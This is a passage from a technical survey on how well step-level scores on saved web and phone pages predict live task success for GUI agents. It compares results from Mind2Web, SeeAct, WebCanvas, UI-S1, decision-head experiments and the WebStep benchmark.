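Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, have studied this problem mathematically. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, consider a task of *T* steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. They assume that the learner's error rate is at most *ε*, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters, and prove that

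*J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε*

where *J* is the expected total cost. The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps and can affect all the steps after it. Once the learner is in a situation that the expert never encountered, the assumption about its error rate no longer applies, so it might pay the full cost at every remaining step. If it always returned to the expert's path immediately, the extra cost would be at most *Tε*.

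With eight steps and a 10% error rate, these limits are 6.4 and 0.8 lost steps. The first is very loose, because an agent that made independent mistakes and never recovered would lose 2.9 steps on average.

A snapshot score corresponds to *ε* here, because the saved pages come from a person's successful path. The theorem therefore shows how little a good page score guarantees. Agents may do better than that guarantee, because general-purpose models have learned from much more than recordings of successful attempts, and many websites make it easy to go back after a mistake.

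Live results show that errors accumulate to some extent. Zheng and colleagues found that all four agents they tested succeeded less often on longer tasks. The gap between SeeAct with automatic grounding and SeeAct with a person finding the elements also widened as tasks got longer. They attribute this to grounding errors affecting later steps.

The error rate may also change during a task. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on recorded phone tasks and found that performance declined gradually rather than dropping suddenly after a certain number of steps. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking declined from about the fifth step, while two models specialised in operating screens stayed fairly stable for longer.

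### The history that the model receives

Mind2Web always supplies the recorded worker's earlier actions, so an error at one step can't affect the next. Those actions also provide a clue about the route the worker took. In real use, the history contains the agent's own actions, including its mistakes.

D2Snap doesn't measure memory, because its prompt includes no history. This matters most when the agent needs information the page no longer shows, such as the first product's price when the task is to compare two products. A model could fail on that page just because the prompt left out something an agent doing the whole task would have known.

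A correct history can also be unhelpful if it differs from the model's usual input. Qu and colleagues tested eight models on five sets of recorded phone tasks. Wherever a model's action matched the recording, they replaced the recorded step in the history with the model's own action and reasoning. Every model improved, by 0.05 to 3.7 percentage points. The gains were mostly on steps where the model had been inconsistent, often late in complex tasks. Accuracy fell slightly on steps the model had already been getting right consistently.

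The experiment used only the model's correct steps, so it doesn't show how much a history full of mistakes would hurt performance. A tester could find which pages in a snapshot dataset depend on memory by running each page with no history, with the recorded history, and with a history that contains one plausible mistake, then checking which results change.

### The same agents on saved pages and live sites

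Zheng and colleagues compared saved pages with live websites on 90 tasks. They had to update some dates and replace tasks that no longer worked. The table gives the percentage of whole tasks completed.

| Agent | Saved pages, no errors allowed | Saved pages, one error allowed | Live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
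| SeeAct, automatic grounding | 3.3 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| SeeAct, oracle grounding | 13.3 | 27.8 | 51.1 |

SeeAct with automatic grounding completed 3 tasks when every step had to match the recording, but 34 on live sites. Saved pages can also overestimate live performance. With one error allowed, Flan-T5 XL completed 22 tasks on saved pages but only 8 on live sites.

The models also ranked differently on live sites. On the three Mind2Web test splits, Flan-T5 XL got 39% to 54% of steps right, compared with 27% to 32% for GPT-4, but GPT-4 completed more live tasks. This is weak evidence, because the live difference was only four tasks and GPT-4's step scores come from a smaller sample. The comparison with SeeAct is more convincing, because SeeAct completed more than four times as many live tasks as Flan-T5 XL despite a lower step success rate on every split. One likely reason is that Flan-T5 XL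 had learned from Mind2Web recordings which actions the dataset's workers tended to choose, which helps more on the test than on a live site.

SeeAct completes more tasks on live sites than on saved pages, and accepting every valid target would close part of that gap. Allowing one error per task, which forgives real mistakes as well as valid alternatives, recovers 8 of the 31 tasks that make up the gap. The other 23 must either have at least two mismatches with the recording or have changed between the tests.

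Röder and colleagues sorted the errors of a later version of SeeAct by hand and found that about half were reasonable alternatives. This allows a rough estimate for the original SeeAct, which got about 38% of steps right on the 90 tasks. If half of its errors were also valid, that rate would rise to 69%, which gives a whole-task success rate of about 14% over an average task of 5.4 steps. If every confusion between duplicate elements was harmless too, the whole-task rate would be about 34%, close to the live rate.

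Accepting every valid target could therefore close about a third of the gap, or most of it on very generous assumptions. Both estimates are probably too low, because the simple multiplication behind them predicts a strict success rate of 0.5% and the actual rate was 3.3%. Even with a complete list of valid targets, the test can't give credit when an agent makes a real mistake and later repairs it. It also can't show whether an agent would finish by another route, because it continues with the next recorded page whatever the agent does.

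*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar reversal. It scores live runs by key nodes, which are states an agent must reach whichever route it takes. If the task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films, the key nodes are opening the page of upcoming films, then filtering by genre and sorting by popularity in either order. The table shows the results for 40 tasks, in percent.

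| Model | Steps right on saved pages | Key nodes reached live | Tasks completed live |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, trained on Mind2Web | 44.3 | 25.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4 | 28.4 | 41.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5 | 35.4 | 10.0 |

MindAct got nearly three times as many steps right as GPT-3.5 but reached fewer key nodes. They differed by only one completed task, so the key nodes are better evidence. Pan and colleagues give two explanations: the websites had changed since MindAct's training data was recorded, and scoring on the saved pages penalised valid alternatives. Their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

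Key nodes also show how far an agent got before it failed, unlike a pass-or-fail result for the whole task. Judging success often requires checking more than the last key node, because reaching it was enough to establish completion in only 46 of the 104 test tasks.

### How well step scores predict live success

Comparing a few agents can show that two tests rank them in a different order, but estimating how well scores on one test predict scores on the other requires many models. Two studies of phone agents have tried to estimate this for semi-online evaluation, which uses recorded screens but builds each model's history from its own output.

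*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called Semi-Online Performance (SOP). The model works through a recorded task, keeping its own actions and reasoning as history. The test stops at the first action that doesn't match the recording. If the model completes *sᵢ* of the *tᵢ* steps in task *i*, its progress is *sᵢ*/*tᵢ*. The SOP score is the average of the mean progress and the share of tasks completed.

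Lu and colleagues compared this score with success on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in working phone apps. They report that a linear fit on the SOP scores accounts for 93% of the variation in AndroidWorld success (*R²* = 0.934). For ordinary step success with the recorded history, *R²* was 0.470 on one dataset and 0.398 on another.

The text doesn't give the number of models in these fits. The paper's tables list SOP, step success and AndroidWorld results for nine models, and across these, *R²* is 0.71 for SOP and 0.50 for step success. SOP still predicts AndroidWorld results better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures. Five of the nine are versions of the same Qwen model, so the set provides less evidence than nine unrelated models would.

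Step success can miss large differences in task completion. Among the nine models, AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-S1-7B got 69.2% and 68.2% of recorded steps right, but they completed 16.4% and 34.0% of AndroidWorld tasks. Their SOP scores, 13.9 and 24.4, reflect this difference. Training the Qwen model on step success with the recorded history raised that rate from 52.7% to 59.0%, but raised its AndroidWorld success only from 14.9% to 15.7%. Training it with its own history raised the two rates to 66.8% and 30.4%.

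Qu and colleagues used a softer version that doesn't stop at the first error. After a mismatch, it puts the recorded action into the history and continues. They published the results for all six models in their comparison:

| Model | Steps right, recorded history | Steps right, own history | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7 | 55.9 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 62.8 | 47.6 |
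| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.7 | 52.0 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0 | 71.7 | 67.0 |

*R²* is 0.48 with the recorded history and 0.62 with the model's own history. The rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, are 0.66 and 0.77. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so both could be due to chance.

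The advantage of using the model's own history also depends on including Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. Without that model, *R²* is 0.67 for the recorded history and 0.65 for the model's own. The table still suggests that step scores can separate weak models from strong ones, but it doesn't show that they can rank models of similar ability. The last three models have almost the same AndroidWorld success, although their step scores differ by more than eight points.

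Scoring a single answer per step can also underrate a model that considers more options. Qu and colleagues found that explicit reasoning lowered accuracy when a model had one attempt at a step, but raised it when one correct attempt out of eight was enough. A working agent is between these two cases, because it can try again but only if it notices that the last attempt failed.

### When a step test leaves out a necessary action

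*Why Generate a Click?* compares the same methods on recorded steps and on working websites. It adds small networks, called decision heads, to a web agent's language model. The heads choose an action from the model's internal calculations, without writing it out as text. One experiment trained the heads and the text-writing model together. The table compares choosing actions through the heads with writing them as text, in percent, for two model sizes. The step scores for the heads come from adding up the paper's published differences.

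| Model and method | Steps right on new Mind2Web sites | WebArena tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, written actions | 36.0 | 11.5 |
| 4 billion parameters, heads only | 39.2 | 3.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, written actions | 42.1 | 11.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, heads only | 42.3 | 4.4 |

The heads were at least as good on single steps but completed less than half as many tasks. An important reason is that they can't write new text. They can only type strings already listed in the prompt, and they leave the answer empty when a task asks a question. Many WebArena tasks require a final answer, but Mind2Web steps involve only clicking, typing and selecting. D2Snap would miss this weakness too, because it doesn't score typed text. The models also had extra training for WebArena, so the results in the two columns don't come from exactly the same networks.

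Another version of the method uses the heads' choice of action when their confidence is high and the text-writing model's choice otherwise. With the smaller model, this raised step success on new Mind2Web sites from 40.9% to 44.0% and WebArena task success from 12.5% to 13.8%. The WebArena gain came entirely from 47 tasks that resembled training tasks. On the other 127, success fell from 4.2% to 3.4%, so the better step score on unfamiliar sites didn't lead to more success on unfamiliar tasks.

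### Tracking page states on working sites

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark that is a compromise between frozen pages and live tasks. It has 1,800 tasks on 10 self-hosted websites. Agents move freely through each site while the software records every meaningful change of state.

This works because each site runs on a formal model of its possible states and actions. When an agent clicks, the site sends the click to the model, which computes the new state and redraws the page from it. The sequence of clicking a search box, typing a query and submitting it is recorded as a single action, "search", so no annotator or judge has to interpret screenshots afterwards.

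Every task has exactly one correct item. The software can add decoys that look the same as the correct item in a list and differ only on their own pages, for example in the seller or the delivery terms. An agent then has to open several items before it can choose. Chung and colleagues divide success into two parts. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before its final action was the correct one. Execution is the share of those cases in which the agent then completed the task. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

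| Agent | Whole task | Exploration | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4 | 43.3 | 78.6 |
| Fara-7B | 35.7 | 47.3 | 75.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1 | 49.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2 | 66.3 | 86.7 |
| OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 89.4 | 92.4 |
| Anthropic's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 93.7 |

The first three agents have similar whole-task success rates, but UI-TARS is better than GUI-Owl at finding the right item and worse at finishing the task. All six agents fail more tasks during exploration than during execution. With three decoys instead of one, the two strongest agents lost about 10% of their exploration success, and the others lost between 26% and 49%.

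WebStep can also compare a successful and a failed run of the same task to find the last state they shared. After that state, the failed run may have taken a different action, finished too early or continued when it should have finished. When it took a different action, the most common one for every agent was opening an item's page. For GUI-Owl, the different action was filtering in 31% of these cases.

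The point where two runs separate is not always where the failure began, because the failed run might have taken a harmless detour and made its mistake later. WebStep also records only actions that change the site's state, so its records don't show whether a missing search came from a bad plan or a click that missed the search button. The agents averaged between 1.5 and 2.7 screen actions for each recorded change of state, but some of those screen actions are ordinary clicks and keystrokes that belong to one larger action.

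The controlled sites leave out some difficulties of the live web, including personalised content, slow-loading elements and complicated logins. The tasks come from templates, and agents can only click, type and scroll.

### Which failures each test can locate

The following table applies the tests to some ways an agent might fail a shopping task.

| Failure | Snapshot test | Recorded path with own history | WebStep | Live task |
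|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't find the search button | Yes | Yes | Only as a missing search | Only by reviewing the run |
| It forgets an earlier price | No, if the prompt has no history | Yes, if it leads to a wrong action | Only through its effect on later actions | Only by reviewing the run |
| It never leaves the wrong product page | Only if the dataset includes that page | No, if the test stops at the first error | Yes | Only by reviewing the run |
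| The shop blocks its browser | No | No | No | Yes |

Testers can also combine these methods. WebStep identifies the last page that a successful run and a failed run shared. A tester could freeze that page, mark its valid target sets and give it to the model without the rest of the agent. If the model still chooses badly, the cause is probably the model or the page representation. If it chooses well, the tester can add the failed run's history and see whether the mistake returns.
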